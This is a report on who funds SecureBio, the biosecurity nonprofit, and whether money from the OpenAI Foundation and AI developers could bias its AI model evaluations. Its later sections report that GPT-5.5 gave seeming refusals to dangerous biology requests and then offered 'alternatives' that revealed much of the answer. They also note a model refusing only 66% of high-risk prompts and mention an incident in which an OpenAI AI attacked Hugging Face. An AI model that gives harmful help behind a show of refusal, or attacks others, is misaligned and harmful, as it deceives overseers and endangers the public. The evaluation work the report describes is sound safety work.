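# Who funds SecureBio: Open Philanthropy, other donors and AI companies

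## What is SecureBio, and how large is its budget?

SecureBio is a nonprofit research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics, including deliberate ones. It has two divisions: SecureBio AI, which tests what artificial intelligence models can do in biology and how much they could help someone cause harm, and SecureBio Detection, which looks for new pathogens in sewage and nasal swabs to warn of outbreaks before they spread widely. In 2024, the latest year with a public tax return, SecureBio took in $7.3 million, 93% of it from gifts and grants, and spent $4.25 million. Its largest donor on the public record for 2023 and 2024 is Good Ventures, a foundation advised by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

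These sums are modest, but others rely on SecureBio's judgement. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its tests in the safety documents for major models, according to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of the AI division's year by SecureBio's executive director and its then head of AI. It is therefore fair to ask whether SecureBio's funding could influence that judgement, and the answer depends on who gives what.

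### From an MIT laboratory to two divisions

SecureBio grew out of the Sculpting Evolution group at the MIT Media Lab, which the biologist Kevin Esvelt leads. Esvelt became known in 2013 for his work on gene drives, which could spread a genetic change through a whole population. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Open Philanthropy began funding Esvelt's biosecurity research in 2019. SecureBio was founded three years later.

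In 2021 Esvelt's group started the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO) to build an early warning system for pandemics. Its researchers use metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, while most disease surveillance tests for pathogens already on a list. They then search the results by computer for signs of engineering or for a sequence that is becoming more common. They worry most about a "stealth" pandemic, in which an infection, like HIV, spreads for a long time before anyone has symptoms.

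SecureBio was founded as a separate nonprofit in 2022, and the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO) became a joint project of SecureBio and MIT. The NAO left MIT entirely in November 2024, according to its *NAO Updates, January 2025* (2025). On 9 March 2026 SecureBio renamed it SecureBio Detection because new contacts kept asking how the NAO and SecureBio were related. The team and its work stayed the same. Anyone tracing the money has to search under both names, and also under MIT, because grants that MIT received for the NAO before the split would not appear in SecureBio's accounts.

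The AI division is younger than the organisation. SecureBio's tax return for 2023, which Intellispect's *Securebio Inc* reproduces, described three programmes, and AI was not among them. They were the NAO; SecureDNA, free software that helps companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous; and a study of the safety of far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs in indoor air. SecureBio finished the far-UVC study that year, and SecureDNA has since become an independent Swiss foundation. SecureBio paid four software contractors a total of about $797,000 in 2023, 28% of its spending, presumably for work on SecureDNA. Much of that year's budget therefore went to work that SecureBio no longer does.

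Ben Mueller, the executive director, writes that the AI work began as a "bootstrapped initiative" in response to AI companies that wanted help understanding what their models could do in biology. In February 2024 he met Seth Donoughe, a postdoctoral biologist in Chicago, who went on to build the team. Its first major product was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark that compares AI models with expert virologists on practical laboratory questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, helped pay for it. Some later tests measure whether an AI agent can plan laboratory work as well as answer questions about it. The division now also supplies lists of dangerous topics that developers use to filter their models' training text, and its customers are largely the same companies whose models it tests.

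The division changed directors in 2026. Donoughe, who still held the post in February, announced later that year that he was leaving for RAND, a policy research organisation, to work on emergency preparedness. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, he says that the decision was his own and that he will stay on at SecureBio as a senior adviser. His successor is Jasper Götting, a virologist by training who joined in spring 2024 to co-lead the VCT and then ran the division's research. Jeff Kaufman, a former Google software engineer, directs Detection. Mueller still runs SecureBio as a whole. The 2024 tax return lists Esvelt as one of five unpaid directors, alongside Sawyer Bernath, Christine Parthemore, Liv Boeree and Michael Specter.

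### Open Philanthropy and effective altruism

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Since then, Open Philanthropy's staff have looked for and recommended grants, and Good Ventures has paid for most of them. The same gift can therefore appear as an Open Philanthropy grant in a press release and as a Good Ventures grant on a tax form.

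Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, with the stated purpose of attracting other wealthy donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that its staff had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, and had directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than double that amount in 2025. A Coefficient Giving grant may therefore be more likely than an Open Philanthropy grant was to include money from donors other than Good Ventures. Its biosecurity programme, which funds SecureBio among many others, has made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million in total, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*.

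Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many of them give to global health or animal welfare. Others prioritize preventing catastrophes that they think could kill a large part of humanity, including engineered pandemics and disasters caused by advanced AI. Open Philanthropy has drawn on the movement's ideas and funded much of it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community among the main recipients of Open Philanthropy's $4 billion.

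Kaufman's career is an example of how the movement supplies people as well as money. From 2009 to 2022, he and his wife, Julia Wise, gave away half their income, more than $2 million. Then someone from 80,000 Hours, an EA career advice organisation, told him that biosecurity projects could now use a programmer. He tells the story in a video profile on the movement's website, *Jeff Kaufman* (2026).

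### How to read a nonprofit's income

SecureBio has received general support, restricted grants and contracts, which give it very different amounts of freedom. It can spend general support on anything within its mission, from salaries to rent, but can spend a restricted grant only on a purpose the donor has named, such as early warning systems. Under a contract, a customer pays for a particular piece of work and can decline to order another. SecureBio's new funding in 2025 included a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, fees from several AI developers for licensing its tests, and a research contract with CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards.

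A fourth case is a gift through a donor-advised fund. The donor puts money into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later tells the sponsor where to send the money. The sponsor is then listed as the giver. Vanguard Charitable, one of the large sponsors, sent SecureBio $190,000 in 2024 with the stated purpose "for recipient's exempt purpose". The name of the account holder is not public.

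The main public document is Form 990, the return that most US nonprofits file each year with the IRS. It shows total income by broad type, spending by category, a balance sheet, and the pay of directors and senior staff. The organisation must also tell the IRS who its large donors are, but it may remove their names from the public copy. Researchers therefore have to look for donors in the returns of foundations and sponsoring charities, which list the grants they paid. Companies and individuals who give directly don't file such lists.

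This method leaves large gaps. *Securebio Inc*, a profile by Grantable, a firm that compiles such returns, lists payments from funders of about $3.5 million for 2023 and only $1.08 million for 2024. SecureBio's own returns report contributions of $4.2 million and $6.8 million for those years, so the profile identifies the donors of only about 16% of the 2024 contributions. This doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong. Some of the missing $5.7 million may be gifts from individuals or companies, some may be on returns that Grantable has not yet processed, and some may be pledges that donors paid later. But these returns alone don't show what share of SecureBio's 2024 income came from any one donor.

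The last of those explanations matters whenever an announced grant doesn't match a tax return. Suppose a foundation announces that it will give a nonprofit $3 million over three years, with no conditions. The foundation pays $1 million a year and lists that amount on its own returns. Under US accounting rules, the nonprofit books roughly the full $3 million as revenue in the first year and nothing in the next two, even if the donor has restricted the money to one project. If the promise depends on a condition, such as reaching a milestone, the nonprofit books the money only as it meets the condition. All of these figures are correct, but adding them together would count the same dollars more than once.

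Open Philanthropy awarded SecureBio $1,420,937 in November 2022, but the payment is listed under 2023 among Good Ventures' grants. The award was 41% of SecureBio's 2022 revenue if SecureBio recorded it when it was promised, or 33% of its 2023 revenue if SecureBio recorded it when the money arrived. Either percentage is defensible until the correct year is known, so any claim about a donor's share of SecureBio's budget should include the year and the accounting method.

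### The yearly totals

Three of SecureBio's tax returns are public, and Grantable's profile gives the figures for all three years. Impala, another compiler of tax data, lists the same revenue and expenses for 2023 and 2024, to the dollar, in *SECUREBIO INC*.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus | Total assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,436,133 | $186,279 | $3,249,854 | $3,261,854 |
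| 2023 | $4,319,125 | $2,853,790 | $1,465,335 | $4,855,240 |
| 2024 | $7,324,329 | $4,251,865 | $3,072,464 | $8,470,365 |

Compilers sometimes make mistakes, as when Kindora's *SECUREBIO INC* gives the share of SecureBio's budget spent on programmes as 7964% instead of 79.64%. But the totals in the table are consistent with the 2023 balance sheet, which lists year-end net assets of $4,715,189. That equals the sum of SecureBio's first two surpluses, as it should if SecureBio started from nothing in 2022.

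Over the three years SecureBio took in $15.1 million and spent $7.3 million, a little under half. The accounting rule above may explain at least part of the gap, since a young organisation that books multi-year promises early will show surpluses first and spend them later. At the end of 2023, $1.1 million of its net assets carried donor restrictions, and donors had yet to pay $383,000 of what they had promised. The other $3.6 million was unrestricted, so SecureBio still had a reserve of well over a year's spending at the 2023 rate.

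Contributions made up $6,816,844 of the 2024 revenue. Another $326,249 was "program service revenue", meaning fees that customers pay for work, and most of the rest was investment income. Fees were only $18,529 in 2023, so 2024 was the first year in which they brought in a noticeable sum, about 4% of the total. The AI industry's share of revenue could be higher or lower than 4%, because a grant from an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum counts as a contribution, as do gifts from private philanthropists, and some of the fees may have come from customers outside the industry. SecureBio reported no government grants in 2023 or 2024, but it may still have done government work, because payment under a contract would normally count as a fee.

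In 2024, SecureBio spent 48% of its total on outside service providers and 32% on salaries and benefits. The large share for outside providers fits how both divisions work. Detection sends samples to other laboratories for sequencing, and the AI division uses a network of outside experts to write its test questions. Salaries and benefits nearly doubled, from $725,537 in 2023 to $1,372,932 in 2024. Part of that rise probably came from the NAO leaving MIT rather than from new hiring. For example, the 2023 return lists William Bradshaw, an NAO researcher and SecureBio's secretary, as working four hours a week without pay, while the 2024 return lists forty hours a week and $122,000 in pay.

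The 2024 figures are a poor guide to SecureBio's present size. The tax authority received the 2024 return on 14 November 2025, more than ten months after the year ended, and Grantable's listing, last updated in September 2026, has no return for 2025. The AI division tripled its headcount during 2025. In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds about a quarter of OpenAI's for-profit company, granted SecureBio Detection $17.2 million, according to SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning*. That grant is larger than SecureBio's total reported revenue from 2022 to 2024.

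## What has Open Philanthropy paid for, and which other philanthropists have given?

Between November 2022 and March 2025, Open Philanthropy awarded SecureBio six grants totaling $9,476,485. Most of the money was for early warning systems or general support, and Open Philanthropy classified less than 1% of it as AI risk funding. Among other philanthropists, the largest recorded donors are Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. In 2023, the other recorded donors together gave more than Good Ventures, though several of them are also part of the effective altruism movement.

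### The six grants

| Awarded | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $1,420,937 | Research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology, over three years |
| August 2023 | $570,000 | Jeff Kaufman's project on pathogen early warning systems |
| November 2024 | $4,000,000 | General support, over three years |
| February 2025 | $3,430,000 | The NAO: more sequencing, and research on early warning |
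| March 2025 | $37,000 | A study of how a group of experts scores on the VCT |
| March 2025 | $18,548 | An online dashboard of AI models' results on biology tests |

The largest award was $4 million in general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support*. Spread evenly over three years, it comes to $1.33 million a year, or about 31% of what SecureBio spent in 2024. But if SecureBio booked the whole award in 2024, as accounting rules would normally require for an unconditional promise, the award made up about 59% of that year's contributions and most of the $5.7 million of them that can't be traced through donors' tax returns.

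The NAO grant was for much more specific work, namely sequencing and research and development on early warning. The largest part, $3.03 million, was for scaling up wastewater sequencing to three runs a week on a machine that reads roughly 25 billion fragments of genetic material per run. At that rate, the NAO would do as much wastewater sequencing in less than four weeks as it did in the first quarter of 2025, when it did more than in all previous years combined. Another $350,000 was for better laboratory methods and for exploring other ways to detect pathogens. The last $50,000 was a reserve in case the NAO found something alarming and had to respond quickly.

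The records differ on the amount of the August 2023 grant. An earlier version of Open Philanthropy's grant page gave $340,000, and the current version gives $570,000, with a note that the amount changed in October 2024. Grantable lists a payment of $507,000 from Good Ventures for this project under 2024. Good Ventures may have paid the other $63,000 at another time, or someone may have swapped two digits in one of the records. The table uses Open Philanthropy's latest figure. The dashboard cost $18,548 according to one Open Philanthropy page and $18,550 according to another.

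### How much of the money is for AI work?

Only the two smallest grants appear in Open Philanthropy's list of grants on risks from advanced AI. They add up to $55,548, or 0.6% of the total. The larger one paid to compare AI models with teams of experts, because the original test had compared models with virologists working alone, according to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*.

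The 0.6% figure may understate Open Philanthropy's funding of SecureBio's AI work, because it is based on which Open Philanthropy programme approved each grant, and SecureBio can spend general support on either division. The 2022 research grant could also have covered some AI work, since its stated purpose is broad and the AI team started during its three-year term. If SecureBio had spent both grants entirely on AI, the share would be 58%. The true share must be well below that, because SecureBio also had other programmes and overheads to pay for, but the grant pages alone are not enough to calculate it.

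The biosecurity programme also covers AI. In a 2026 call for proposals, *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, its staff warned that AI could make it easier for malicious people to develop new biological weapons. A grant labelled biosecurity could therefore be for testing AI models.

Mueller and Donoughe credit the AI team with securing the multi-year Coefficient Giving grant of 2025, but they don't give an amount. This could be Open Philanthropy's $4 million award under the grantmaker's new name, if the AI team received its share in 2025. However, Open Philanthropy made that award in 2024, to the whole organisation, so I lean towards thinking this was a separate grant.

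 If it is separate, the total is higher than $9.5 million, and the share for AI could be far above 0.6%.

### Grants to Esvelt's group at MIT

Open Philanthropy first supported Esvelt's group in March 2019, when it recommended $1 million over two years for his work on global catastrophic risks, global health and animal welfare. In March 2021, it recommended another $1 million over two years for biosecurity alone. A later grant of $2,648,881 over three years was mainly for the early detection of biological threats.

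These three grants come to $4,648,881. Open Philanthropy's list of biosecurity grants also includes $264,000 in general support for the Media Lab, apparently from 2025, but the entry doesn't mention Esvelt. None of this money counts toward SecureBio's total, but the early detection grant probably supported the NAO while it was still at MIT.

### Other donors

The table below leaves out Good Ventures. Most of the figures come from Grantable, but those for Fidelity Charitable and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative come from Kindora, which rounds them and doesn't give the year.

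| Donor | Year | Amount | Part of effective altruism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | $1,200,000 announced | Yes |
| Aphorism Foundation (Reid Hoffman) | 2023 | $1,160,000 | No |
| Founders Pledge | 2023 | $548,000 | Yes |
| Founders Pledge | 2024 | $342,159 | Yes |
| Waking Up Foundation | 2023 | $270,000 | Sympathetic to it |
| Effective Ventures | 2023 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Rethink Charity | 2023 | $36,922 | Yes |
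| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Not given | $25,000 | Closely linked |
| Vanguard Charitable | 2024 | $190,000 | Donor unknown |
| Fidelity Charitable | Not given | $66,000 | Donor unknown |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 2024 | $40,000 | Donor unknown |

It is unclear whether SecureBio ever received the $1.2 million grant that the FTX Future Fund announced in March 2022. The fund was the grantmaking arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. By the end of June 2022, the fund had reported 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, but it was unclear how much of that it had paid out, according to a news report reproduced by Longterm Wiki. SecureBio's 2022 revenue exceeded its Open Philanthropy award by about $2 million, which is enough to include the FTX grant, but the money could equally have come from others. If FTX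 did pay, its bankruptcy estate could have tried to recover the money. The $1.2 million is best left out of any total until SecureBio or the estate clarifies what happened.

Hoffman's gift is the largest from a donor outside effective altruism. The Aphorism Foundation gave it as general support, and the foundation's tax filings, published by the news organisation ProPublica, list Hoffman as its president. He was on OpenAI's board until March 2023. The Waking Up Foundation is connected to the writer Sam Harris, who has often promoted effective altruism's ideas about giving, but it isn't one of the movement's own institutions.

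For 2023, Grantable lists $1,420,937 from Good Ventures, 41% of the recorded money, and $2,074,922 from five other donors. Four donors associated with the effective altruism movement (Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Effective Ventures and Rethink Charity) together gave 59%. Hoffman gave 33% and the Waking Up Foundation gave 8%.

The dates make this comparison less certain. According to Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation*, the foundation's tax year runs from July to June. Good Ventures could therefore have paid the $1,420,937 between July and December 2022 and listed it in the tax year that ended in June 2023. In that case, none of SecureBio's recorded gifts for calendar 2023 came from Good Ventures.

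### Whose money does Founders Pledge give?

Founders Pledge is a charity that encourages entrepreneurs to give away part of their wealth and advises them on where to give it. It also runs a donor-advised fund, according to ProPublica's *Founders Pledge Inc*, so a donor may have chosen a grant made in its name. Yang's *10 of Founders Pledge's biggest grants* explains that donors choose many of its grants, while others come from funds that its staff manage. SecureBio has probably received both kinds. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* mentions grants to SecureBio from its fund for global catastrophic risks.

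The $548,000 gift in 2023 probably came from Tallinn. In the second half of that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which recommends grants to him and a few other funders, recommended that he give SecureBio $548,000 in general support. The amount and purpose match those in the Founders Pledge record, so including both would probably count the same money twice.

There may be a similar overlap in 2024. Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation together gave SecureBio $382,159, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for SecureBio and SecureDNA that year totaled $382,000. The match could easily be a coincidence, but if it isn't, about a third of the money was meant for SecureDNA.

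Founders Pledge isn't fully independent of Open Philanthropy either. Open Philanthropy has given it $5 million in four grants since 2020, mostly for general support. The two organisations also share many ideas about which causes matter most, though this doesn't mean Open Philanthropy chose SecureBio on Founders Pledge's behalf.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and SecureDNA

To choose grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits evaluators, called Recommenders, who each estimate how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant. A computer program then allocates money for each Recommender in turn, according to their estimates. The funder decides how much weight each Recommender gets and can adjust the final amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says this method favours applicants that at least one Recommender is excited about, so a large grant doesn't mean the whole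 group agreed.

The fund has recommended money for SecureBio in four rounds. It has also recommended money for SecureDNA, a project that screens DNA orders, and since 2024 has named SecureBio as the charity that receives the SecureDNA grants.

| Round | For SecureBio | For SecureDNA, through SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $548,000 | None |
| 2024 | $254,000 | $128,000 |
| 2025 | $754,000 | $1,500,000 |
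| 2026 | $927,000 | $692,000 |
| Total | $2,483,000 | $2,320,000 |

In 2023, SecureDNA's main grant of $803,000 went directly to its Swiss foundation. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The Fund warns in both that some recommendations may never become grants.

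Nearly half of the money in the table was therefore for SecureDNA. If SecureBio's forthcoming 2025 tax return lists the $1.5 million as a contribution, it will overstate both SecureBio's funding and Tallinn's support for its AI and detection work.

In the 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a new funder, Dustin Moskovitz, alongside Tallinn, who had provided all the money for SecureBio in the earlier rounds. Of the $927,000 for SecureBio, $896,000 is from Moskovitz and $31,000 is from Tallinn. Moskovitz is also behind Good Ventures, so 97% of this grant is not support from an independent donor. Tallinn's recommended gifts to SecureBio over the four rounds total about $1.6 million, which is still more than Hoffman's. Tallinn too has a connection to the AI industry, as an early investor in Anthropic.

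### Small donors

The NAO has also asked the public for donations, while acknowledging that some gifts might displace money from Open Philanthropy. Suppose the NAO wants to spend $4 million and Open Philanthropy would cover whatever other donors don't. If someone gives $10,000, Open Philanthropy can give $10,000 less, freeing that money for its other grants and leaving the NAO's budget unchanged. To increase the NAO's budget, a donor has to fund something Open Philanthropy would have turned down, or give after Open Philanthropy has fixed the size of its grant.

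## How much comes from AI companies and governments, and does it compromise SecureBio's judgement?

In August 2026, the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio Detection $17.2 million, the largest publicly recorded gift to SecureBio. SecureBio's AI division also earns money from companies whose models it tests, though almost none of those amounts are public. There is no public evidence that any of this money has changed a finding. But subtle leniency would be hard for outsiders to detect, and AI companies have more direct ways to influence SecureBio than the OpenAI Foundation's grant.

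### The OpenAI Foundation's grant

In May 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who directs Detection, met Yo Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at OpenAI. Shavit wanted to prepare for models that could seriously help someone cause a pandemic. Kaufman shared his notes with his colleagues, and most replied that OpenAI could start by not building such models. Kaufman thought this was largely fair, but he reasoned that other companies would keep going even if OpenAI stopped, so the world would need better defences either way. Shavit introduced him to Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder. Shavit and Zaremba then moved to the OpenAI Foundation and continued the talks that led to the grant.

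In the year that the grant covers, SecureBio mainly wants to cut the time from collecting a sample to getting a usable result from fourteen days to three, sequence an average of 80 billion read pairs a week (each pair comes from one fragment of genetic material), and collect nasal swabs in three more cities. It expects most of the time savings to come from faster transport, automated laboratory work and quicker data processing, with little new research. The sequencing target is slightly above the 75 billion a week that Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant was meant to pay for. SecureBio's laboratory already has the capacity to meet the target, but has run well below that level because supplies are expensive.

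The grant is about four times what SecureBio spent in 2024 and 1.8 times the total of Open Philanthropy's six listed grants. Per year, the OpenAI Foundation is giving about thirteen times as much as Open Philanthropy's largest award provides.

The funding's short term matters for independence because, unless Detection shrinks again, SecureBio will soon need to replace most of that money, and the OpenAI Foundation is an obvious place to ask. One critic told Kaufman that several years of guaranteed funding would have been a real gesture of independence from OpenAI. He replied that SecureBio had asked for only one year, and that this might have been a strategic mistake on his part.

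### Other money from AI companies and their staff

| Source | What the money is for | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Detection, for one year | $17.2 million |
| AI developers | Evaluations of their own models; licences for SecureBio's tests | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Research grants | None for SecureBio alone |
| Anthropic employees | Gifts | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Biology evaluations | $331,800 ordered, under a $3 million ceiling |
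| EU AI Office | Biology evaluations, over three years | None for SecureBio alone |
| PHC Global | Sequencing samples from US military facilities | None |

When SecureBio evaluates a company's model, the company typically pays. OpenAI, for example, covered SecureBio's costs for testing GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Mueller and Donoughe mention other projects with AI developers in 2025, such as measuring how human experts score on a test and checking the quality of evaluations. SecureBio also licenses its tests to several developers. The closest published figure to a price is the $326,249 in fees SecureBio reported for 2024, which came from all its customers and predates much of this work.

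SecureBio has also received several grants from the Frontier Model Forum. One, from its AI Safety Fund, paid for tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the fund with several philanthropic donors, including Jaan Tallinn. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives a total of more than $5 million for 11 recipients, an average of roughly $450,000, but no individual amounts. Pooling the money makes it harder for any one company to reward or punish a grantee, but it doesn't protect a grantee whose findings the whole industry would dislike.

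Gifts from Anthropic's employees are the least visible of these sources, because the donors' names wouldn't normally appear on a public tax return. Kaufman says the gifts raise the same concern as the OpenAI Foundation's grant, because SecureBio tests Anthropic's models too.

### Government contracts

SecureBio's US contract is with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Federal Compass' *AI ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES BOA*, a listing by a firm that compiles contract data, dates the agreement to August 2025 and gives its ceiling as $3 million. The agreement only sets terms for later orders, without committing CAISI to spend that amount, and the one order listed, from October 2025, is for $331,800. Signature Science (2025), a Texas contractor, announced a CAISI agreement for similar work with the same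 $3 million ceiling, so the ceiling is weak evidence of how much CAISI intends to buy from SecureBio.

The European contract supports the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. SecureBio (2026) says it will supply ready-made tests such as the VCT, develop new ones and measure how experts score on them. SecureBio is one of at least six members of a consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The consortium will also give the AI Office threat models and assessments of leading AI models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

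The tender was worth €9 million across six lots, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025), and SecureBio's consortium won one lot. If the lots were equal and the consortium's six members split theirs evenly, SecureBio would get €250,000 over three years. The real split could be quite different, but SecureBio's share is almost certainly far smaller than the OpenAI Foundation's grant.

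SecureBio's Detection team has also done government work through a company, PHC Global. In the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025), the team reported sequencing weekly samples from US military facilities for the company.

Public money creates less of a conflict for the AI division, since neither CAISI nor the AI Office sells AI models. But the known amounts are so far too small to replace what SecureBio gets from philanthropists and the AI industry.

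### What separates the money from the evaluations?

SecureBio may spend the OpenAI Foundation's grant only on Detection, and keeps it in a separate account. Both sides wanted this restriction, and the foundation made it a condition. The grant places no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may publish or say. Detection and the AI division have separate leaders, budgets and deliverables, and nobody in Detection reviews the AI division's evaluations before they go out. Kaufman has also told Jasper Götting, who runs the AI division, that he agrees Götting's division shouldn't consider whether a finding might keep Detection from getting another grant.

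The separation isn't complete. Ben Mueller runs all of SecureBio, under a single board, and the AI division has helped Detection build a tool that sorts suspicious genetic sequences for human review. The AI division also has some stake in the grant, even though it can't spend any of it. If the OpenAI Foundation pays for Detection, SecureBio could spend more of its general support on AI, and if the grant ends, the divisions may have to compete for that support.

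SecureBio's published principles for its evaluations build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators to which it belongs. It accepts no funding that depends on results. It asks some companies to cover the costs of their evaluations and does others without payment, and it promises to say which applies in every public report. Developers see the report before publication and can identify confidential business information to be removed, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also keeps some test questions private to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the ones it has shared.

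These rules should stop a company from buying a particular result, but they can't remove an evaluator's hope of being hired again. The principles also don't cover a gift to one division from a foundation tied to a company that the other division tests. A rule on such gifts, or on whether staff may own shares in AI companies, would naturally belong in the fuller Conflicts of Interest Policy that the principles refer to.

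### Did the pending grant soften SecureBio's reports on OpenAI?

Kaufman's main evidence of independence is the GPT-5.5 assessment. In April 2026, he had been discussing the grant for months and the signs were very positive, but the foundation hadn't decided. The AI division's leaders knew this and still published a report with several concerns about the model. In Kaufman's view, the most serious was that GPT-5.5 would appear to refuse a dangerous request, then offer an "alternative" that gave away much of the answer. He writes that the safeguards were illusory on those tests.

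SecureBio's report is milder than this suggests. Its opening summary describes "relatively robust refusals" in conversations with the model and doesn't mention the false refusals, which appear in the detailed results. It does warn that refusals could weaken when testers reworded their requests, and that the model could help experts plan sophisticated work.

There are good reasons for a mixed verdict. OpenAI had switched off a separate content filter for the tests, so SecureBio couldn't tell how well the finished product would refuse harmful requests. Its three experts spent about 22 hours talking to the model, which usually steered them towards safer topics. Kaufman doesn't work on evaluations, so the AI team's wording may simply be more accurate than his.

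Still, leniency would be easiest to miss in the choice of what to put in a summary. SecureBio has much less room to be lenient with scores, because it gives many models the same questions and publishes the comparison.

A second report is better evidence for Kaufman's side. SecureBio's AI team stated plainly in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that OpenAI's next flagship model refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. The result is unflattering to OpenAI, which released the model to a limited group in June 2026, less than two months before the grant announcement.

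The wording around it is friendlier. SecureBio expects its analysis to help OpenAI "continue to deploy AI models that lessen the risk of biological misuse", and thanks the company for the opportunity to test. This could be ordinary courtesy. But SecureBio doesn't state in that summary whether OpenAI paid, so readers have to go to the full technical report to find out.

Two reports can't rule out a small bias. Kaufman worries that SecureBio could gradually become more generous without anyone asking it to, and he has invited readers to point out anything unfairly positive about OpenAI or Anthropic. He also asks them to look for places where SecureBio is too harsh because it wants to seem independent. He says that if anyone uses Detection's funding to put pressure on the AI team, he will make it public and resign if necessary.

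### Would Apollo Research have refused the grant?

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has a stricter rule. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally charges a fair market price for evaluations, but refuses "miscellaneous grants or investments" from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

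On the more sensible reading of its rule, Apollo would have to refuse money from the OpenAI Foundation. The rule is presumably meant to stop a company from winning favour with money unrelated to the evaluation. The foundation's endowment is its stake in OpenAI, and the two have almost identical boards. If such a foundation were exempt, any company with a charitable arm could get around the rule. Read literally, though, the rule might not cover the foundation, because it is legally separate from the for-profit company for which SecureBio evaluates models.

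Restricting the grant to Detection wouldn't solve this, because Apollo's rule applies to the whole organisation. To comply, SecureBio would have to make Detection a separate nonprofit again.

Apollo also received an AI Safety Fund grant, in the same round as SecureBio, so some of its own grant money came from a fund that AI companies support. Apollo may treat pooled money differently, or may have accepted the grant before it adopted the rule. It also charges for evaluations, so it has the same reason as SecureBio to want repeat customers.

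### Does the grant make OpenAI less careful?

The money could do harm even if SecureBio's evaluations stay honest, because OpenAI may put less effort into making its models safe if it thinks the world is better defended against pandemics. Kaufman thinks this effect is real but small, because the grant would help detect an attack earlier without preventing most of its damage, and it covers only one of several ways that biology could cause mass harm. He also objects that the same reasoning might justify increasing the danger on purpose to motivate companies, which he considers a terrible idea.

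His largest concern is that OpenAI could use the grant as political cover, pointing to it when regulators or the public ask what the company is doing about biological risk, and so avoid more costly measures. He says nobody should accept the grant as an excuse. But he also notes that many people dismiss engineered pandemics as science fiction, so a company that mainly wanted good publicity could do better by paying for museum visits or rural ambulances.

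The critic who wanted longer funding thought Kaufman was too relaxed about both risks. The critic called OpenAI reckless, citing its response to an incident in which its AI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and feared that SecureBio's work would give OpenAI licence to keep advancing its models' biological abilities. Kaufman agreed that OpenAI was reckless, but asked how the grant would give it licence, or how refusing the money would slow it down, if it was going to press ahead regardless.

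This is a good answer to the claim that the grant changes OpenAI's own decisions. It is a weaker answer to the worry that the grant gives OpenAI political cover, because that depends on how outsiders react. A reckless company might still change course under pressure from a regulator, so a grant that reduced that pressure would do harm. There's no obvious way to measure this effect, but one grant for sewage and nasal swab testing probably doesn't reduce the pressure by much.

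### Fees and access

The critic also objected to companies paying for evaluations at all, and said that disclosing the conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* likewise argues that the conflict is inherent, because many evaluators are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

Kaufman accepts that fees are a closer tie than the grant, since they go to the team that does the evaluation. But his biggest worry by far is that companies decide who gets to test their models and on what terms. An evaluator that criticises a company too harshly risks losing access to its next unreleased model, which no donor could restore, whereas SecureBio could replace a lost fee with a donation.

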